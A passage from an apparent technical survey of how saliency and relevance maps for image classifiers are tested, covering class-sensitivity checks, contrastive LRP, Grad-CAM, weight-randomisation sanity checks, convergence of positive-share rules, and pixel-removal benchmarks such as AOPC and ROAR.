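Two years earlier, Mahendran and Vedaldi had reached a similar conclusion without a theory. They point out that a backward pass depends on the unit it starts from and on what the forward pass recorded about the image, namely the switches and which units were active. For a photograph of a house, they kept the recorded information fixed and started from the most active unit in a layer, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all units. The resulting pictures barely differed, especially when the pass started from the class scores.

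This was true of the gradient as well, which seems to contradict Nie and colleagues. Both findings can be right, because a gradient map can change at almost every pixel and still have its largest values on the same object. A distance between pixel values measures the change, but a person looking for the highlighted region may not notice it. Comparing maps both pixel by pixel and after blurring is therefore worthwhile.

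Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the recorded switches and pattern of active units to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The phase gives the position of each wave and the amplitude gives its strength. If the amplitudes are randomised but the phases are kept, the edges of the image remain visible.

To measure how much this information reveals, they trained networks to reconstruct images from features with different parts of it. Compared with using the pattern of active units alone, the error was 36% lower with switches alone and 46% lower with both. This fits the earlier evidence that the outline in a map can come from the forward pass.

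A map's position can also mislead, because a unit in a convolutional layer receives input from only part of the image and its map is confined to that part. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that maps covered the same area when they replaced the filters in the backward pass with random ones. A compact map is therefore not evidence that the unit detected a particular object.

These results also affect how to interpret Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of single units. The nine images they chose for each unit were representative of it before the deconvnet ran, and what the images have in common can still show what the unit detects. Readers can learn much less about a unit from its deconvnet picture for a single arbitrary photograph.

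### The same check on relevance maps

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* that LRP's maps often don't depend on the class, even though LRP starts from the class score and conserves it. They used the *z*ᴮ rule in the first layer and α = 1, β = 0 in the others. For AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, they explained the three most probable classes and a random group of ten others. The maps for each image were almost identical. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" both showed both animals.

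Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on 200 images, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. For one group of methods, including LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, the index was very close to 1. For the others it was between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, they scaled the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to run from 0 to 1. The absolute differences between the two maps came to only 0.000371.

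Gu and colleagues attribute the problem to the active units and the switches, which determine which pixels can receive relevance and are the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation and trace the problem to the repeated mixing of positive shares, which pulls every starting signal towards the same map. The basic rule sends relevance through the same active units and switches, yet its maps do change with the class, which supports Sixt and colleagues' view.

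As described earlier, using the basic or epsilon rule in the fully connected layers helps the map change with the class, but how much it helps depends on the network. ResNet50's final averaging step sends the same signal back to every position in the last feature maps, and Sixt and colleagues found that combining rules did not solve the problem in that network.

### Subtracting the map of another class

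Gu and colleagues propose to remove what the classes have in common. Contrastive LRP computes a second relevance map *R*′ for everything that is not the class, subtracts it from the ordinary map *R*, and keeps the positive part:

max(0, *R* − *R*′).

They obtain *R*′ either by spreading the class's score evenly over all other classes and propagating it from there, or by reversing the signs of the weights that lead to the class score. In both cases, *R* and *R*′ start from the same amount, so the maps need no rescaling before the subtraction.

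In the eight-filter example, both versions subtract (0.75, 0.25) from A's map of (0.67, 0.33), which leaves (0, 0.08). For B, the result is (0.08, 0). The contrastive maps assign A to the second pixel and B to the first, matching the signs in the basic LRP maps. But the values are only a twelfth of the score, so a contrastive map should be reported with the size of the difference.

On photographs containing both zebras and elephants, contrastive LRP highlighted only the animals of the class being explained, even when there was a herd of each. Gu and colleagues report that the maps always differed between classes but did not always make sense.

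They also ran two tests on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In the first, they kept the strongest part of each map and checked whether it lay inside the box around the labelled object. Contrastive LRP did much better than ordinary LRP. In the second, they covered a square of 9 × 9 pixels at the map's highest point with average pixel values and measured how far the output for the correct class fell:

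| Map | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| LRP | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.20 | 0.39 |

Guided backpropagation ranked first on VGG16, although its maps hardly change with the class. A method can evidently find one pixel that matters to the correct class without telling classes apart, especially if the photograph has one main object. The zebra and elephant photographs test class sensitivity better, but Gu and colleagues give no figures for them.

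Contrastive LRP, the version with reversed weights, also works for hidden units. Gu and colleagues used a photograph of a toyshop to map eight active units in the first fully connected layer of VGG16. Ordinary LRP gave eight nearly identical maps. The contrastive maps highlighted different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda, though two of them highlighted the same tiger. Covering the spot found for a unit usually reduced that unit's activation more than it reduced the others'.

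Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not fix the problem. If two maps are nearly the same because the method has lost most of the information about the class, their difference contains only the little that remains.

For a method that does respond to the class, subtraction is easier to justify. Wang and Wang proposed in 2022 to subtract the maps of all other classes, each weighted by its probability:

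*M*(c) − Σ α(k) · *M*(k), with α(k) = *P*(k) / (1 − *P*(c)),

where *M*(c) is the map of the class and the sum runs over the other classes k. In the earlier example with scores of 3 for "dog", 2 for "ball" and 1 for "cat", this means subtracting 73% of the map for "ball" and 27% of the map for "cat".

Up to a constant factor, the result is the same map as starting from the probability instead of the class score. The derivative of *P*(c) is *P*(c)(1 − *P*(c)) with respect to the score of class c and −*P*(c)*P*(k) with respect to the score of class k, and dividing the second by the first gives −α(k). The probability is therefore the better starting point for showing what favours "dog" over its rivals, although the class score is better for explaining "dog" alone. The two maps match only if the backward pass treats positive and negative signals alike, which guided backpropagation does not.

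Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments on a network that distinguishes 200 species of birds. They used photographs for which the second most probable species had a probability above 10%. They kept only the regions that supported one species according to a map, blurred the rest, and ran the network again. The maps came from a version of Grad-CAM that keeps negative values. The figures are that species' share of the probability of the top two:

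| Species explained | Original photograph | Ordinary map | Contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 71% | 75% | 86% |
| Second most probable | 29% | 46% | 76% |

The contrastive maps were thus much better at finding what distinguishes two similar birds. Eriksson and colleagues also report that the approach works for vision transformers.

### Combining guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM

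Another remedy keeps the sharp guided map and takes the information about the class from elsewhere. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the feature maps *A*ₖ of the last convolutional layer. For each one, they average the derivative of the class score over all positions, which gives a weight *g*ₖ. The Grad-CAM map is

ReLU(Σ *g*ₖ*A*ₖ).

The rectifier keeps only the regions that support the class. In VGG-16, the map has 14 × 14 values. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges this map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map.

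In a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the guided backpropagation maps for the two classes were very similar, while the Grad-CAM maps each covered the right animal. Multiplying the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" gave an image of the cat's stripes, ears and eyes, without the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that people identified the explained class more often from these combined images than from guided backpropagation alone.

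In the combined map, only the 14 × 14 Grad-CAM values reliably depend on the class. Each covers about 16 × 16 pixels of the photograph, so the map is less precise about the class than it looks. Grad-CAM can show that the cat's region supports "tiger cat", but the stripes stand out within this region because of the guided map, which would also show them for "boxer". A reader therefore can't conclude that the network chose "tiger cat" because of the stripes.

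Even when a map changes with the class, it should be shown with the network's score for that class. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the photograph so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as robustness, and it also means that a convincing map for a class doesn't show that the network assigned that class a high probability.

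### Uses for maps that ignore the class

A map that fails the check can still help find the main object in a photograph. In the outlining test described earlier, only 215 of the 445 categories were among the classes the networks had been trained on. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the networks had learned what objects look like in general. For finding objects, it is an advantage that the map doesn't depend on choosing the right class.

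Such maps can also show what information each part of a network retains. Zheng and colleagues start a guided backward pass from all the activations of a chosen layer rather than from a class score. Anything missing from the resulting picture must have been lost at or below that layer. In VGG-16, colour disappeared in the lower layers and the background disappeared in the higher ones.

They use this to study errors. VGG-16 had labelled a photograph of a loupe, a small magnifying glass, as "tub". As they moved the starting layer up, colour and background faded, while a drain and a human figure became more prominent. This suggests where the features of a tub came from, but the pictures alone can't prove that these features caused the error.

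Zheng and colleagues also fed guided maps back into a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, as if they were photographs, and measured how much the network's evidence for its decision changed. The images fell into two groups, depending on whether the map was nearly enough to reproduce the decision, and the network made more mistakes in the group where it was not. The maps could therefore help to flag doubtful decisions, even though they don't show why the network preferred one class to another.

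Sixt and colleagues also allow that a map may be useful even if it ignores the last layers of the network. In brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, for example, small local features can be enough to predict the disease, and the scans contain no competing object. Such a map would be misleading for a photograph with a dog and a cat.

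## Checking that the map depends on the trained weights

Switching to another class changes only the weights that the backward pass uses in the last layer. The weight randomisation test replaces trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether the map changes. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one can't show what the network has learned, so it can't be used to find a fault in the training.

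In the small network from the earlier sections, suppose the weights of *f* change from (2, −1, 1) to (1, −3, 2), while the hidden units' weights stay the same. For the input (3, 1, 2), the score drops from 1 to −7.

| Method | Original map | Map with new weights | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −3, −1) | (1, −4, −3) | 0.89 |
| Basic LRP | (6, −3, −2) | (3, −4, −6) | 0.77 |
| Deconvnet, starting from 1 | (2, −1, −1) | (1, 1, −2) | 0.50 |
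| Guided backpropagation | (2, −2, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 1.00 |

The guided map keeps exactly the same pattern, although the score has changed sign. Other weights, such as a positive weight for *h*₂, would have changed the pattern, so a single random draw isn't enough to judge a method.

### The original test and its results

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The steps are:

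1. Make a map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others trained. They randomised Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages. They repeated the test with a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, both trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothes.

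Their main measure was the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels by value in the two maps. They computed it with and without the signs. For ImageNet they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and a measure that compares their edges.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changed at any stage |
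| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | The signs changed almost at once, but the outline of the object remained |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the photograph, then multiplies by the input. This multiplication explains the last row. Suppose four pixels have the values 8, 4, 2 and 1, with gradients of (1, −1, 1, −1) in the trained network and (1, 1, −1, −1) in the random one. The two gradients are at right angles, but the products are (8, −4, 2, −1) and (8, 4, −2, −1). Their rank correlation is only 0.2 with signs but 1 without them, because the absolute values are identical. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map whatever the weights are. Basic LRP equals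 gradient times input in a rectifier network, so judging its maps only by their outlines can lead to the same mistake.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images instead of randomising the weights, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient maps differed greatly from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but their guided maps still gave positive values to most of the digit.

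The result for guided backpropagation was partly due to a software fault. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the original code kept guided maps identical when the lower layers were randomised. In their own test, the guided map still didn't change when they randomised the last layer of VGG-16. Guided maps therefore hardly depend on the later layers, which is consistent with Nie and colleagues' results for partly trained networks, but the tests don't show that the maps ignore the weights altogether. The finding about later layers has influenced practice. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review of 75 studies by Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), lists it as a disadvantage of guided backpropagation.

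### Why positive shares converge to one map

Sixt and colleagues found that many LRP variants fail the test too, and gave a mathematical reason. With α = 1 and β = 0, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix of shares, none of which is negative. Suppose every layer has the matrix

[[2, 1], [1, 2]],

which turns a signal (*a*, *b*) into (2*a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*). Dividing by 3 would make the shares add up to one, but this only changes the scale. The columns of the matrix are the maps for signals that start at the first and the second unit:

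| Number of layers | Starting from the first unit | Starting from the second unit | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.9973 |
| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) | 0.9997 |

Each new column is a sum of the previous columns with positive weights, so it lies between them. The angle between the columns shrinks with every layer until they all point in nearly the same direction. A matrix whose columns all point in one direction has rank one and can be written as ***c*γ**ᵀ, a column times a row. Multiplying it by any signal ***v*** gives

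***c*** · (**γ**ᵀ***v***),

which is the fixed vector ***c*** times a single number. The later layers affect only that number. Software usually rescales maps before displaying them, so only the number's sign remains visible. A starting signal of (1, −2), for example, gives (−39, −42) after four layers, which is almost the same map with its sign reversed.

Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. A 1 × 1 convolution fails the last condition because it doesn't mix positions. The signal then converges separately at each position, and the later layers can still make one region stronger than another. Overlapping 3 × 3 filters gradually mix the whole image. In the last stage of ResNet-50, the grid is only 7 × 7, so a few such layers mix most of it.

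Negative entries can prevent convergence, but they don't always. The matrix [[1, −1], [1, 1]] rotates every signal by 45 degrees, so the columns of the product stay at right angles however many layers there are. With [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], the columns approach exact opposites, and their cosine is −0.9997 after four layers. A rule that allows negative relevance therefore still has to be tested for convergence.

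### Which methods converge in trained networks

To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues left the network and the image unchanged. They replaced the backward signal at a late layer with two random vectors, propagated both back to the pixels, and computed the cosine between them at each layer. They did this for 200 images on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network. Every method except basic LRP and DeepLIFT reached a cosine of at least 0.99, though the α = 5, β = −4 setting converged less strongly on VGG-16.

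| Method | Converges? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with α = 1, β = 0; deep Taylor decomposition | Yes | The matrices are non-negative, so the theorem applies |
| LRP with α = 2, β = −1 | Yes | Measured, not proved |
| LRP with α = 5, β = −4 | Less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 | Stronger negative shares, which also make the map noisy |
| PatternNet | Yes | A layer's learned patterns mostly point in one direction |
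| PatternAttribution | Yes, but more slowly | Measured with one set of patterns |
| Deconvnet, guided backpropagation | Yes | The theorem doesn't apply, because rectifying the signal is not a matrix multiplication |
| Basic LRP | No | It equals gradient × input |
| DeepLIFT | No | Positive and negative relevance affect each other |

Convergence doesn't require a very deep network. With α = 1 and β = 0, the median cosine was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but a negative weight can turn one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged as well, which is consistent with the explanation.

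They also ran the weight randomisation test on VGG-16. Random weights sometimes reversed the sign of an LRP map, so they compared each new map and its negative with the original and kept the higher SSIM. For the converging methods, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even after they randomised some of the convolutional layers. The maps from combinations of LRP rules did change, but mostly through rescaling of parts of the pattern.

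A more recent result is consistent with this explanation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that a variant called SplitLRP was insensitive to them. The paper attributes this to the variant's non-negative weight matrices.

### Results can depend on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail this check. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network should rely on it and a random network may respond to it too. The maps for both networks then show the digit, and their similarity is not evidence for or against the method. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers use to test it.

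They designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on something that a random one would not single out:

- A network learned to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. For an intact digit, its guided map clearly differed from that of a random network.
- Images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both the gradient and the guided maps highlighted the relevant object.
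- Images combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. After training a ResNet18 to an accuracy of about 77%, both kinds of map focused on the espresso. Before this training, they highlighted both photographs.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that gradients and guided backpropagation both pass the test, but that it may be too weak to distinguish them. Their examples refute the claim that guided maps are independent of the network. However, they compared whole networks rather than randomising layers separately. The lower layers could have learned not to respond to the baboon. A guided map would then leave it out even if the rule lost all information from the later layers. The experiments therefore don't contradict Sixt and colleagues.

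### What random upper layers leave unchanged

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include several of LRP's inventors, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that even a perfect map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are random. They give three reasons.

First, the upper layers receive only what the lower layers pass on. A pixel that the lower layers don't respond to can't affect the score, whatever the weights above them are. In the small network, the gradient for the input (3, 1, 2) is always a mixture of (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the weights of the two active hidden units. This is why the gradient in the opening example still had a cosine of 0.89. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a trained VGG-16 and randomised the rest five times. In the LRP maps, a lake and some grass stayed irrelevant each time, while the outline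 of a fish and a golf ball remained visible.

Second, skip connections carry information around the random layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores still correlated clearly with the original ones. The relevance that passed through the random layer changed a great deal, but most of the relevance went through the skip connection and hardly changed. An almost unchanged map was correct here, because the network's output had changed little.

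Third, strongly activated units tend to contribute the most even when the weights are random. Suppose two units have activations of 10 and 1, and each gets a random weight from the same normal distribution with mean zero. If the stronger unit's contribution is positive, the weaker unit's is larger only 3% of the time. With a hundred units at an activation of 1, their combined contribution would be larger 25% of the time. The bright regions of a map are therefore likely to stay bright after randomisation.

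These arguments explain why a map should stay partly the same, but not why some maps hardly change. Sixt and colleagues' measurements with random signals used the same lower layers, skip connections and activations for every method, so the differences in convergence must come from the rules.

### Noise and similarity measures

Binder and colleagues' other objection is that a noisy map gets a better score. For two patches *A* and *B*, SSIM contains the factor

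(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as a nearly perfect result. The same applies to rank correlation and, after normalisation, to the squared difference between maps.

As a calibration, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise. The average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures, so a program that ignored the network and returned new noise each time would pass the check easily. Gradients in deep rectifier networks also resemble noise, so a low similarity may reflect either their dependence on the weights or their instability.

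This may help explain why two tests disagree. On three networks, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than the gradient methods under weight randomisation, but better when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the effect on the output. Binder and colleagues conclude that weight randomisation should only be used to check whether the weights affect a map, not to rank the methods that pass.

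Cosine similarity can mislead in the other direction. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a map produced by a vision transformer's own architecture. After full randomisation, the map's cosine similarity with the original was still 0.963, although the rank correlation had become negative. The top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce. A smooth map without negative values has a large constant part, which keeps the cosine high. The vectors (41, 40) and (40, 41) in the earlier example have a cosine of 0.9997, yet they rank their two pixels in opposite orders. Sixt and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on the cosine alone, because SSIM, which also compares how the values vary within each patch, was close to 1 too.

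### Two revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of this check, both of which avoid leaving trained lower layers beneath random upper ones.

The smooth version of the test reduces noise in the maps before comparing them, by adding slight noise to the image 50 times and averaging the resulting maps. It randomises the network from the bottom upwards. Averaging made gradient maps look much more stable under randomisation but hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removed accounted for only a small part of the gap.

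The efficient version doesn't compare the maps directly. It sorts the values of each map into bins and computes the entropy,

ξ = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of pixels in bin *i*. The result is the relative rise in entropy after randomising the whole network. In a map of four pixels, a split of three and one between two bins gives an entropy of 0.56, and an even split gives 0.69, so going from the first to the second is a rise of 23%. Pure noise is about equally disordered before and after, so it gets a score near zero instead of a nearly perfect one.

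Under the efficient version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient, the reverse of the original finding. This doesn't show that guided maps depend on the later layers, since the test randomises the lower layers too. The entropy also doesn't depend on where the values are, so a map could score zero when all its highlights shift to another object, or score well when its outline stays the same. In some settings, random noise ranked above the epsilon rule and Grad-CAM, though only by small margins.

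Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests' reliability from 0 to 1. A reliable test's results should stay stable after slight disturbances to the image or the network and change after severe ones. One of the new versions scored highest in all 16 comparisons, but the top score was only 0.74, and many of the differences were small. The maps from every method they tested changed to some degree under randomisation, so all the methods passed the plain yes-or-no test.

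### What a result shows and how to run the test

A failed test is informative if randomising layers changed the class scores a great deal but not the map. The map then can't explain what those layers contributed, although it may still show what the lower layers respond to. The measurements with random signals and the maps' insensitivity to the class both support this conclusion for guided backpropagation and LRP with α = 1 and β = 0.

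Passing the test shows much less than failing it. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient, because a map can pass and still be uninformative. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gets gradient × input and LRP to pass with a small modification, which compares the maps of all classes and sets some pixels to zero. This may improve the maps, but passing the test doesn't prove that it does.

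The following procedure avoids most of the known problems:

1. Use images with several objects, and explain a class that depends on only one of them.
2. Randomise the last layer first and then work downwards. Randomise the whole network as a separate test. Include the biases and the normalisation constants, and repeat everything with several random draws.
3. At each stage, compare the class scores with the original ones. If they have hardly changed, the map shouldn't change much either.
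4. Keep the signs of the map. Divide each map by the square root of its mean squared value, since dividing by the maximum lets one extreme pixel rescale all the others. For LRP, also compare the original with the negative of the new map.
5. Use at least two measures, such as SSIM and the overlap of the top 10% of pixels.
6. Run the same comparison on an edge detector, which ignores the weights, and on fresh random noise. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, likewise compares all its results with reference conditions.
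7. Add slight noise to the image and map it again with the trained network. If this changes the map as much as random weights do, the method may have passed only because it is unstable.
8. Report whether the map responded at each stage, without ranking the methods that did.

If randomising the later layers changes the scores but hardly changes the map, sending two random signals back through the trained network helps to find the cause. If both signals produce nearly the same map, the rule is losing the information from the later layers. If they produce different maps, the original map more likely stayed similar because the lower layers were still trained, and randomising those as well will test this.

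## Testing whether the highlighted pixels matter

A map can change with the class and the weights and still highlight pixels that had little effect on the decision. The pixel-removal test checks for this by destroying the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how fast the class score falls.

### Destroying regions in order of importance

Bach and colleagues first tried this by flipping single pixels in black-and-white images. In 2015, Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs. The steps are:

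1. Make a map for the class the network predicts.
2. Divide the image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and rank them by the map's values.
3. Replace every pixel in the top region with a random value and record the class score.
4. Do the same to the next region, leaving the earlier ones destroyed, and continue for *L* steps.
5. Average the fall in the score over all steps and all images.

The result is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

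AOPC = 1/(*L* + 1) · ⟨Σ (*f*(*x*⁽⁰⁾) − *f*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾))⟩,

where *x*⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after *k* steps, the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *L*, and the angle brackets stand for the average over images.

Suppose an image has three regions and a score of 10. Destroying the regions from most to least important lowers the score to 6, then 5, then leaves it at 5. Measured from the original score, and counting the intact image, the falls are 0, 4, 5 and 5, so their average, the AOPC, is 3.5. In the opposite order, the scores after each step are 10, 9 and 5, so the falls are 0, 0, 1 and 5, and the AOPC is 1.5. Both orders end with the same ruined image, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking.

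Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and MIT Places and SUN397, which show scenes. One network classified the ImageNet images, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes. The researchers destroyed 100 regions of each image, or 15.7% of its area, and repeated the test ten times with new random values. For comparison, they also destroyed regions in a random order.

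LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of α = 2, β = −1. The deconvnet came second and was clearly better than a random order. Gradient maps came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than a random order.

Samek and colleagues give two reasons for the gradient's poor result on SUN397. A derivative describes small changes, whereas the test replaces whole regions. The SUN397 images also differ from the photographs the network was trained on, which may make the network's derivatives unreliable on them. The first reason alone does not explain the result, because the same network's gradient maps beat the random order on MIT Places, at least for the first regions.

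The five researchers who designed and ran the test had all worked on the original LRP paper, so they were testing their own method, which won. They point out that the test doesn't use conservation and that they kept LRP's earlier settings instead of tuning them. Both points are fair, but a map scores well if it highlights evidence for the class, which is the aim of LRP and not of the gradient or the deconvnet. The researchers also left guided backpropagation out of the comparison.

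They compared the size of the maps as compressed image files as well. For ImageNet, the averages in kilobytes were:

| File format | Gradient | Deconvnet | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |

Regular patterns compress well, so a noisier map makes a larger file. The file sizes therefore support the impression that LRP's maps were the least noisy. They can't show that the highlighted pixels mattered to the network's decision, since a plain grey rectangle would make a smaller file than any of the maps.

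### Retraining on the damaged images

The main objection to this test is that the patches of random pixels can themselves lower the score, because the network's training images contained no such patches. The same objection applies to Zeiler and Fergus's grey square.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

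Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore trains new networks. In every training and test image, they replaced the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels that a map ranked highest. They then trained five networks from scratch on the altered images and averaged their accuracy. A lower average indicates a better map.

Hooker and colleagues showed what retraining corrects by using artificial data in which only four of 16 inputs were informative. They removed the inputs according to the worst possible ranking, which put the twelve useless ones first. Accuracy fell early without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until all twelve useless inputs were gone.

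On ImageNet, the accuracies after retraining were:

| Pixels removed | Random order | Edge detector | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.7% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 72.3% |
| 50% | 69.1% | 71.6% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| 90% | 63.5% | 65.9% | 66.8% | 70.4% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that the gradient and guided backpropagation are no better than a random ranking. But with 10% of the pixels removed, guided backpropagation did a little better than a random order on ImageNet and on their bird and food collections. Samek and colleagues destroyed only 15.7% of each image, so the two tests mostly examine different parts of the ranking. A map can put some useful pixels at the top and still order the rest badly.

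The treatment of signs also matters. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive to the most negative. A guided map often gives the two sides of an edge opposite signs, as the edge filter did earlier, so removing only the positive side could leave the edge visible to a new network. This would help explain why guided backpropagation did better when they ranked pixels by magnitude. With 90% of pixels removed, it improved by about 8 percentage points, which put it slightly ahead of a random order.

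Averaging the squared maps of 15 noisy copies of each image gave a larger improvement. With guided backpropagation, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 15.5% when 90% of the pixels were removed. The individual guided maps must therefore contain useful information that ranking pixels by the signed values of a single map doesn't reveal. Averaging without squaring helped much less, and it made the gradient's result worse.

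A drawback of retraining, however, is that the new network isn't the one the map explains. Suppose two pixels each give away the label and the original network uses only the first. A correct map highlights that pixel, but when the test removes it, the new network learns to use the second and is just as accurate, so the map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend removing different numbers of pixels, since accuracy should drop once every copy of the information is gone. They didn't test LRP or the deconvnet, and they warn against treating the result for guided backpropagation as typical of similar methods.

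### Blurred maps get better scores

A method's ROAR score also depends on the shape of the regions it highlights. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applies ROAR to the small photographs of CIFAR-10. When guided backpropagation chose which pixels to remove, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are much smoother, was among the best methods. The paper's own method was slightly behind, but smoothing its maps closed the gap.

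Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show how strong this effect can be without any map. They removed half of each bird photograph in a standard collection and retrained the network. It reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the pixels around a small gap reveal what was there, while a large gap can hide the whole bird.

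In a revised version of the paper, presented in 2026, Song and colleagues blurred the maps of several methods before running ROAR, including gradient × input, the equivalent of basic LRP. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant meant to correct some of ROAR's faults.

The blur used only the map, not the network or the photograph, so it can't have added information about the network. Song and colleagues prove this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, and give a small example in which a map loses all such information but scores better. An image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label is the value of the first. The original map points to the first pixel for half of the models and to the second for the other half, so removing the pixel it points to removes the information that determines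 the label only half the time. If we make every map point to the first pixel, the map no longer depends on the model, but removing that pixel always removes this information.

Guided backpropagation is at a disadvantage here because its maps consist of fine lines. Samek and colleagues' test reduces the problem by destroying blocks of equal size for every method, but a map can still score better if its blocks are next to each other. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's smoothness along with its score. Another precaution is to blur all the maps equally and check whether their ranking changes.

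### Images with a known answer

Arras, Osman and Samek use a task in which they know where the evidence is, so they don't have to damage images. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, a network answers questions about computer-generated pictures of three to ten objects on a grey surface. For a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the map should highlight the sphere.

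Their main measure, mass accuracy, is the share of the map's total that falls on the right object:

mass accuracy = *R*(object) / *R*(image),

after converting all values to positive ones. A second measure, rank accuracy, takes as many of the highest-ranked pixels as the object has and counts how many lie on it. The test used 39,761 simple questions about single objects, of which the network answered 98.2% correctly. The averages for the correct answers were:

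| Method | Mass on the target | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0, with *z*ᴮ at the pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
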